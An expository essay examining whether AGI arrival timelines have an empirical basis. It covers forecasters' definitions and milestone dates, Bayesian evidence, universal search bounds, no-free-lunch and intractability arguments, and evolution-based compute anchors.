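# Can the time needed to reach artificial general intelligence be estimated from evidence?

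## What is being estimated, and the argument that it cannot be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and most of them give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the arrival date of AGI or a stated substitute for it. A timeline might give a 10% chance of arrival by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2080. Headlines usually include only the median, which is 2033 in this example.

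Many timelines are calculated from computing power. The forecaster assumes how much computation AGI needs, looks at how much the largest AI projects use now and how fast that use is growing, and calculates when it will reach the assumed amount. In a made-up example, if AGI needs a thousand times as much computation as today's largest project uses, and use quadruples every year, the wait is about five years, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Critics object to the assumed amount because someone must first find a design that works, and nobody knows how large that search is. They argue that a date that leaves out the search has no empirical basis.

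### The date depends on the definition

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a demanding threshold for AGI by defining it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected one within two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* relays that forecast from a Wall Street Journal profile, along with a test Hassabis has proposed. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis's forecast had shortened during the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he expected it in three to five, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

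Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Legg, plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030.

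OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and on 3 September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the new GPT-6 Astra model qualified. "I think we're there," he said, though he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term now serves marketing.

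One way to avoid the vagueness of "AGI" is to forecast a more precisely defined milestone. The AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, three members of the group gave separate median dates for this milestone, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's median was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. An Automated Coder might still be a poor lawyer or biologist, so using these dates to estimate when AGI will arrive also requires an argument about how quickly automated coding leads to everything else.

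The group tracks later milestones for that reason. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that the Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They were therefore more confident about the first milestone than the second, though they made both forecasts in the same week from the same evidence.

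Katja Grace and colleagues found much larger gaps in their 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to work, it was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues cite this 69-year difference in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. They add that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. They also found that definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

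### Computation, training and search

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense. In a training run, they repeatedly give the network examples or tasks, measure how badly it does, and adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. The algorithms are the procedures that determine how the network is laid out, how large each adjustment should be, and which examples the network sees when.

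Forecasters count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Since a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, forecasters often use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. A project with ten times the physical computation of one in the base year, and algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

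All of this describes the resources a run needs once somebody has decided what to run. The resources needed to make that decision are a separate quantity. For example, a baker trying to make a good gluten-free loaf might bake two hundred loaves, throw most of them away, and spend a winter of evenings working out what went wrong. The loaf that finally works takes a bag of flour and fifty minutes in the oven. Anyone can estimate the flour and oven time by looking at the finished loaf, but they can't tell from it how many loaves came before.

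For AGI, the training effort is the computation used by the one run that produces the finished system. The search effort is all the work of finding out what to run, including failed designs, experiments and researchers' time. How much the two differ depends on what is still missing. If a larger version of a present design would be enough, the search is nearly over and training is most of what remains. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, it could still take a long time to reach, even if the final training run needs only modest computation.

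More computation speeds up only some parts of a search. The AI Futures Project's model separates several inputs to AI research. Coding determines how quickly a project can set up its experiments, and computing power limits how many it can run. A third input, which the group calls research taste, covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. More computing power lets a project run more experiments but doesn't improve its choice of which to run. The model also allows for the possibility that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, in which case each further step takes more effort than the one before.

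### What would count as evidence

To have an empirical basis, a date needs observations behind it, and "evidence" here has an exact meaning. An observation is evidence about the date if it is more probable under some dates than under others. Take two candidate periods, A and B, and an observation E. Probability theory gives the effect of E on the odds between them:

odds of A against B after E = odds before E × P(E if A) ÷ P(E if B)

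The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the observation gives no reason to change the timeline estimate, however impressive it is. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the estimate should change.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considers the opinions of people inside AI companies, some of whom expect an Automated Coder by 2029. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt the date, so the fact that some do must count at least a little in its favour, "though far from conclusive". The effect may be small. To take invented numbers, if the chance of finding such optimists is 90% when the Automated Coder does arrive by 2029 and 60% when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and finding them raises a 50% probability of arrival by 2029 to 60%. If AI companies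 attract and reward optimists whatever the truth, the two percentages are closer together and the evidence is weaker. If the percentages are equal, the optimists' opinions provide no evidence.

The same test applies to a forecasting model, because the date it produces is only as empirical as the inputs that determine it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it based only some of its model's parameter values on observations and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". A guess can be well judged, but changing it changes the date even when there is no new evidence.

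With this meaning of evidence in hand, three complaints about AGI dates come apart which sceptics and their opponents often run together.

- **No narrow estimate exists.** Observations fail to pack most of the probability into a short period, such as a decade. Some forecasters would accept this about their own work. In August 2026 Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027 and the 90th was October 2070, a spread of 43 years.
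- **No bound exists.** An upper bound is an amount that the search will not exceed, and a lower bound is an amount that it cannot fall below. Neither is an estimate of the amount itself. A baker who somehow knew that the recipe would take fewer than ten thousand loaves would have an upper bound, and would still have no idea whether to expect it by Easter.
- **No evidence bears on the date at all.** Every observation so far is equally probable whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2300, so every likelihood ratio is 1.

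If no evidence bears on the date, no observation can supply a bound or a narrow estimate. But evidence can bear on the date without supplying either. A forecaster can have grounds for thinking the 2030s likelier than the 2130s while being unable to exclude either, and a spread of 43 years is still much narrower than the range that complete ignorance would leave. An argument that nobody can name the decade of AGI's arrival may therefore be sound without showing that dates have no empirical basis.

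### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

In its full form the argument has five premises.

1. An estimate of the date needs the size of the search and the speed of searching, or a reliable substitute for them.
2. Evolution, the only completed search for general intelligence, gives no usable bound.
3. Estimates from brains and from scaling laws cover the final training run and leave out the search.
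4. Reference classes and statistical priors say nothing about this particular problem.
5. Trends in the capabilities of AI systems do not show where AGI lies on them.

Conclusion: dates for AGI lack an empirical basis.

This is an argument by elimination. Premise 1 states what a forecaster needs, and premises 2 to 5 each rule out one source of it. The conclusion depends on whether the list of sources is complete and how weak each source is. The sceptic can conclude that no evidence bears on the date only if every source is worthless, but can conclude that no narrow estimate exists if all the sources are weak, even in combination.

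Estimating how long a search will take requires knowing both its size and its speed. A baker who tries ten loaves a week will finish in twenty weeks if the search takes two hundred loaves, and in nearly four years if it takes two thousand. Even if we know the weekly rate precisely, we can't tell which it will be. The sceptic argues that AI forecasters are in the same position, because they have good figures for the growth of computing power but none for the amount of searching left. To make up for that missing figure, they would need something observable that tracks how near the search is to its end.

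Evolution seems to provide an upper limit on the computation needed to build artificial general intelligence. It produced human brains without a designer, so a forecaster may argue that engineers, who can plan, will need no more computation than evolution used. Sceptics reply that nobody can estimate that amount with any confidence. They add that only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone to ask how hard it was, so its success on Earth may be little evidence of the difficulty.

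Estimates based on brains and scaling laws look more solid. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated the computation needed to train a system comparable to the human brain. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a network's error and the computation and data used to train it. On the sceptic's account, both give careful estimates of what a training run would require, but only for someone who already knows how to build the system.

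A forecaster who lacks a theory of the problem can still use statistics. One method takes a reference class, a set of past cases such as long-sought inventions, and calculates how often they succeeded per year of trying. Another starts with a prior, a probability assigned before looking at any details, and lowers it as years pass without success. Sceptics object that the time powered flight took, for example, depended on facts about flight, which have no bearing on minds, and that a different choice of past cases would have given a different rate.

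That leaves the AI systems themselves, whose progress researchers can plot. The most prominent measure is the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system completes half the time. Extrapolating this trend gives an arrival date only if someone decides which time horizon counts as arrival. Lifland and colleagues conceded in August 2026 that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both figures use a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. The shorter horizon, newer measurements and a faster estimated trend together moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

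## Why knowing that a solution exists does not say how long finding it takes

A computer program is a string of bits, so building AGI amounts to finding a string that behaves as an AGI when run. If human thinking is a form of computation, at least one such string exists. But finding a solution can take a long time, even if it is short and easy to check. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an OpenAI model proved a result in number theory in 2026 that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and Ben Green of Oxford then shortened the proof to five pages, which an expert can check in hours.

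### What makes a search long or short

Suppose a baker has 10,000 possible recipes and 50 of them make a good loaf. If the baker picks at random, finding a good one will take about 200 attempts on average, which is 10,000 ÷ 50. With 20,000 recipes, 100 of them good, the average is still about 200. The average length of a random search depends on the share of candidates that work, however many candidates there are.

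How long a search takes depends on how much the searcher learns from each failure, even when the solution and the set of possibilities stay the same. Suppose that only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strings of 100 bits works. If the searcher learns only that an attempt failed, the search will take something like 10³⁰ attempts. If each failure also comes with a count of how many bits were right, the searcher can change one bit at a time, keep the change if the count rises and undo it if the count falls, and reach the solution in about 100 attempts.

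Computer scientists call this method hill-climbing. They picture the candidates as points on a landscape, where height is how well each one performs, and the searcher keeps stepping upward. The search stalls where the ground is flat, because nearby candidates perform equally well. It can also end at the top of a hill that isn't the highest. For example, a baker might spend months perfecting a rice-flour loaf when the best loaf needs buckwheat.

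Nobody knows how rare workable algorithms for intelligence are, or whether small improvements lead to them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two possibilities. In the first, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human brains. In the second, workable algorithms are rare and no such path leads to them, so evolution needed extraordinary luck. Either possibility is consistent with the existence of human brains. According to the paper, the difficulty of the search depends on "unknown facts about the space of algorithms for intelligence".

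### A search that always succeeds

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that will find a solution to any problem if a solution exists and a computer can check it. Levin recalls noticing that constructions similar to those in Andrei Kolmogorov's work on measuring information gave every search problem an algorithm that was optimal "up to a constant factor".

The blog post *Universal Search* (2003) explains the method using factoring, the problem of finding whole numbers that multiply to give a larger one. It works as follows:

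1. Make a list of all possible programs.
2. Spend half the computing time running program 1, a quarter on program 2, an eighth on program 3, and so on down the list.
3. Whenever a program outputs an answer, check it. For factoring, this only takes a multiplication or division.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

Most of the programs do nothing useful, and many never finish. They can't block the search, because each one gets only its fixed share of the time. If program 3 needs 1,000 steps to find the factors, including the check, the whole search takes at most about 8,000 steps.

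In the version that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes, a program's share depends on its length. A program of L bits gets a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the time. (The shares add up to no more than the whole if the programs use a code in which none of them is also the beginning of a longer one.) This gives a limit on the total:

time for the search ≤ 2ᴸ × (running time of the program + time to check its answer)

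The method needs no insight into the problem, but it pays for that through the factor 2ᴸ, which doubles with every additional bit.

| Length of the program | Equivalent in typed characters | Factor 2ᴸ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 10 | about 10²⁴ |
| 100 bits | 12 or 13 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 125 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 8,000 bits | 1,000 | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ |

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, warns that Levin's search method may be extremely slow even when a ten-byte (80-bit) program solves the problem quickly. If that program took a millionth of a second, the guaranteed upper limit on the search time for one computer would be about 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

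Levin's method therefore gives a finite upper bound on the search for AGI, provided that a suitable program exists and a computer can test for it. But forecasters cannot use this bound to rule out any date. Nobody knows L for AGI. The program need not contain all the finished system's knowledge, because a short program could learn the rest in training. But even a 1,000-character learning program would put a factor of 10²⁴⁰⁸ in the bound, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

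A computer can check a factorisation almost at once, but a test for AGI would have to give every candidate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the factor 2ᴸ also multiplies the time that test takes. Hutter devised an algorithm that avoids this factor and runs at most about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves the problem, but it adds a fixed delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the program is correct. It also requires an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter concedes that for poorly specified problems it "does not help at all". AGI is poorly specified, since even the people building it define it in different ways.

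A better universal search method is unlikely to avoid a search time that grows exponentially with the length of the program it must find. Trevisan considers any puzzle whose solution a computer can check quickly. Some program has the solution written into it and prints it. Nobody knows that program in advance, but it is not much longer than the puzzle and runs almost instantly. If search time grew only modestly with program length, such as with the square of the number of bits, a universal search would soon reach this program and solve the puzzle. The same would hold for every such puzzle, which would prove that P = NP. That equation means that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

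Most scientists believe that P and NP differ, according to 凤凰网. The question was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026). But on the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs.

Prior knowledge can shorten the search. A search that gives the right program a share P of its computing time takes 1/P times as long as running that program alone, whatever the reason for choosing that share. Schmidhuber used this in the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a method that starts with a probability distribution over programs and reuses its solutions to earlier tasks. If earlier work fixes all but 60 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the factor falls from 10³⁰¹ to about 10¹⁸. Human researchers likewise start from designs that already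 do part of the job. To calculate how long the remaining search will take, a forecaster would need to know how many bits are still missing given everything researchers know today, and nobody has a way to measure that.

### Why evolution cannot have searched blindly

Evolution produced human intelligence without any researchers, but it did not do so by blind guessing. In 2004 the AI researcher Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth, as Shulman and Bostrom report. If each creature is one trial of one genome, the higher figure is enough to try every sequence of about 66 letters once, since DNA has four letters. The human genome is about three billion letters long. Baum concluded that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

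Many different genomes would have worked, but a blind search would still have been very unlikely to find one. Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters, of which 900 can vary freely and 100 have to be exactly right. Those 100 letters amount to 200 bits, so a blind search would need about 10⁶⁰ trials to find this one gene, and an animal needs thousands of genes. Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum did not consider trials on other planets. Adding 10²² planets with as many creatures as Earth would raise the coverage from 133 bits to about 206, which is enough to find one such gene but not two.

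These numbers did not stop evolution because offspring inherit a genome that already works and differ from their parents in only a few places. Natural selection can keep the changes that help, so later attempts build on most of what worked before. Baum also argued that the way genomes are organised is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. The count rules out a landscape with no useful structure, but it doesn't show how smooth the path to intelligence was or how much computation repeating it would take.

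Attempts to evolve software show the same thing on a small scale. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a project that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". That sentence has 17 characters, or 136 bits at eight bits each. Guessing it blindly would take about 10⁴¹ attempts, so partial success was clearly guiding the search. Even so, 15 more characters took about a thousand times as many generations. Yampolskiy also found no case in which researchers had evolved a program from scratch, without help, that would take an average programmer an hour to write.

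Yampolskiy blamed the computational complexity of the problem as researchers were then attempting it. Neural networks now write far longer programs because they are trained on code that people have already written. The difficulty Yampolskiy measured applied to one way of searching, and it was a poor guide to how soon computers would write software another way.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to imply that a general learner cannot be found. Suppose a computer has to learn whether each of eight inputs is labelled 0 or 1, and it has seen the labels of seven. Two labellings fit those seven, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 possible labellings are equally likely, every method of guessing the eighth label has a 50% chance of being right. The theorems generalise this result to show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better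 than any other on cases it has not seen.

The result depends on that average. Nearly all possible labellings of a large set of inputs have no pattern, so a method that exploits patterns gains nothing on them. Real problems are a tiny and unusual subset of these labellings. In photographs, for example, neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and a cat shifted to the left is still a cat. The layout of a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, suits such regularities. Researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias.

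Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the theorems allow a good model to exist for any particular computable function. Whether a learner's bias fits the world is an empirical question, so anyone who argues that learning must fail, or that it will succeed, needs evidence about the world. The theorems don't establish whether researchers will ever find the right bias for AGI, or how many biases they will have to try.

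### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what would be a lower bound. They argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which means that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind".

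Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who faces a problem that they call AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of m bits. Out of the set B of all behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ contains those that a human might display in situation s. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and human behaviours from a probability distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

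P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The margin may shrink as the situation length n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If a quarter of all behaviours are human-like and d is 2, a program for situations of 1,000 bits passes with a success rate of 25.0001%. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n.

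Other conditions also make the problem easier. Ingenia's data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and they allow that it may run quickly. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the messier problem that real engineers face must be at least as hard.

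The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a problem known as Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of n-bit strings, each with a one-bit label, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, so it has no quick solution unless every problem in NP has one. The argument then runs by contradiction:

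1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. Since that problem is intractable, M cannot exist.

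### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy traces the error to what D stands for. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But at step 2, M must learn from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as somewhat unnatural, with "no special connection to human cognition".

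Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same when ImageNet labels replace human behaviours, so the proof would also show that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks had learned to do by 2012. It would also imply that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a task that only requires averaging each picture's brightness and comparing it with a threshold.

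Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Records of people playing chess follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images. A distribution can be easy to sample but impossible to learn. Guerzhoy gives the example of behaviour generated with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. But no one has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles behaviour generated this way.

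One could defend the proof by arguing that human behaviour may include the output of every algorithm, even the unlearnable ones, because people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this ability as a reason to think cognition is very general. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they would have to write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier problem. Hiding the steps can make the problem impossible, but only in an uninteresting way, like asking a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. People also mostly carry out algorithms that somebody already knows, and the data could include code for them.

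Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof in its current form. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of the permitted kind if NP-hard problems are intractable. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and leaves open whether someone could repair the argument. A repair would need to define human-like behaviour with mathematical precision and allow for learners whose inductive biases happen to suit it.

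The dispute depends on the difference between the worst case and the actual case. A worst-case result shows that any method will be slow on some problems in a family. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. Satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves at most two variables. The general result therefore does not show whether a particular list of conditions is hard.

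*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) raises the same issue about mathematical proofs. Finding proofs is provably hard when the problem covers infinitely many statements, but this matters less if the statements mathematicians care about are much easier than the hardest ones. AGI is also a single target in one particular world, rather than a family of problems. Even for a family, NP-hardness describes how the time grows as problems get larger. It doesn't give the number of operations for a problem of a given size, so it could not supply a date even if the proof by van Rooij and colleagues were sound.

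### The structure has to be observed

To exclude an early date, a theorem would have to show that every route to AGI is long, including routes that start from what researchers already know. No existing result shows this. The only lower bound from theory is trivial, since it requires only that someone run and test at least one candidate program. The search could take anywhere from that single trial to Levin's astronomical limit, depending on how working programs are arranged among the rest and how much today's designs already exploit that arrangement.

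Observations can provide evidence about these facts. Small changes to a design are more likely to keep producing small gains across many kinds of task on a smooth landscape than on a flat one with a few isolated peaks, so seeing such gains should shift a forecaster's odds toward a shorter search. The shift may be small, because a smooth slope can lead to the top of the wrong hill. Van Rooij and colleagues quote a version of this worry from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who accept that AI is climbing rapidly but ask whether it is climbing "the right hill".

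The sceptic is therefore right that we cannot determine the size of the search from mathematics. But mathematics does not support the stronger claim that no evidence bears on the date.

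## Evolution as an upper limit on the computation needed

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Over several hundred million years, it produced humans from animals without brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air could fly before anyone built an aeroplane.

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that begin from this fact. The first, about difficulty, is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it before long. The second, about computation, is that engineers could simulate natural selection on computers, and if they ran as much of it as took place among our ancestors, they should get comparable results.

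Some forecasters use the computation estimate from this argument as an upper limit, known as the evolution anchor. The limit holds only if intelligence didn't evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck and if engineers can search at least as well as evolution did. The history of life can't establish how well engineers search. Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about AI researchers needs its own evidence, and that enough optimism makes the evolutionary argument unnecessary, because sufficiently clever researchers would succeed even at problems that evolution was extremely unlikely to solve.

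### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom asked in 2012 how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They left out earlier developments, such as the chemistry that powers cells, because an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't have to reinvent them. The calculation has four steps:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
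2. Adding birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect it. Fewer than 10⁷ people lived before farming, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run. More abstract models, which treat groups of neurons together, might cut that to 1 FLOP/s per neuron. The most detailed models need about 10¹⁰.
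4. Fitting a billion years into one year means running everything 10⁹ times faster than life.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their low end is a thousand times smaller than the product of their lowest inputs.

The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress in computing would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace would increase speed by a factor of 10¹⁵, bringing the K computer's successors to 10³¹ FLOP/s. The conclusion is therefore doubtful if the requirement is 10³¹ FLOP/s but clearly true if it is 10³⁴.

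These figures are speeds, so to get the total computation we have to multiply them by the length of the run, which is one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. The corrected range is roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the total directly. Its threshold was transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. As Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

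10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The 10¹⁶ seconds are the time since the first neurons, which Cotra put at about 600 million years ago. The 10²¹ animals are the average number alive at any moment. Cotra assumed that the typical animal was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10,000 operations per second. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would add only about as much computation as the worms, and there were no humans for most of the period.

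The animals in Cotra's estimate together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons would also perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s at 1 FLOP/s each, so the low end of their range nearly matches Cotra's estimate. The other ten orders of magnitude in their range come entirely from uncertainty about how much detail in a neuron matters. Researchers haven't settled this even for the human brain, for which Ahuja and Schmidt note estimates from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

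Cotra did not treat 10⁴¹ as a hard limit, and allowed a 10% chance that the algorithms of 2020 would need more. But a planned search might need much less, because much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence. Bigger brains use energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer running artificial selection could test directly for intelligence and avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings would be large, but find no basis for estimating whether they would be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

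### The cost of an environment

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that simulating evolution requires simulating the animals' environment as well as their brains. How an animal's neurons fire depends on what it senses, which the real world provided during evolution but a simulation has to calculate. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo had to keep track of a Go board as well as run a neural network.

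Sempere offers two points of comparison but no total. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a supercomputer for weather forecasting can perform 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals by assuming that such machines run for the whole 10¹⁶ seconds. The Minecraft hardware would perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For the weather, they used an older atmospheric simulator, rated at 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which would perform 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Adding even the larger total to 10⁴¹ FLOP would increase it by only about four parts in a trillion.

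But those totals are based on a single copy of Minecraft being able to hold every animal on Earth. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals needed its own copy, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, far more than simulating the brains. The two would take equal computation if there were one Minecraft machine for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. Nobody knows how detailed an environment must be for intelligence to evolve, so Sempere's objection could change the total by almost nothing or by many orders of magnitude.

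Engineers might do better with an artificial world than with a copy of nature. Shulman and Bostrom find this plausible, since a designer could build an environment that rewards abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that would be enough, then gave up. They realised that an estimate based on a smaller or simpler world would reflect only their guess about what would have been enough for evolution, and would lose the anchor's appeal of being based on what really happened.

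### Counting atoms and sunlight

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose rejects counting only neurons. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that DNA is what evolves, and that natural selection acts on it through the survival of whole organisms. A neuron's activity therefore matters only through its effect on survival, and the same is true of the heart, the gut and the weather. On this view, a safe upper bound has to include everything down to the molecules.

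Meandering Moose takes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, then multiplies by 10⁶ to include other life and the surroundings. That makes 10⁴⁴ atoms. At 1 FLOP/s per atom for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The post prints 10⁴⁰ atoms and 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but its own factors give the figures here, and Ahuja and Schmidt also use 10⁶⁰.)

Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10⁶ arbitrary. They also think 1 FLOP/s per atom is far too low, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed to simulate them grows faster than their number. Meandering Moose doesn't expect anyone to need this much computation, and concludes only that the true upper limit may be vastly higher than Cotra's.

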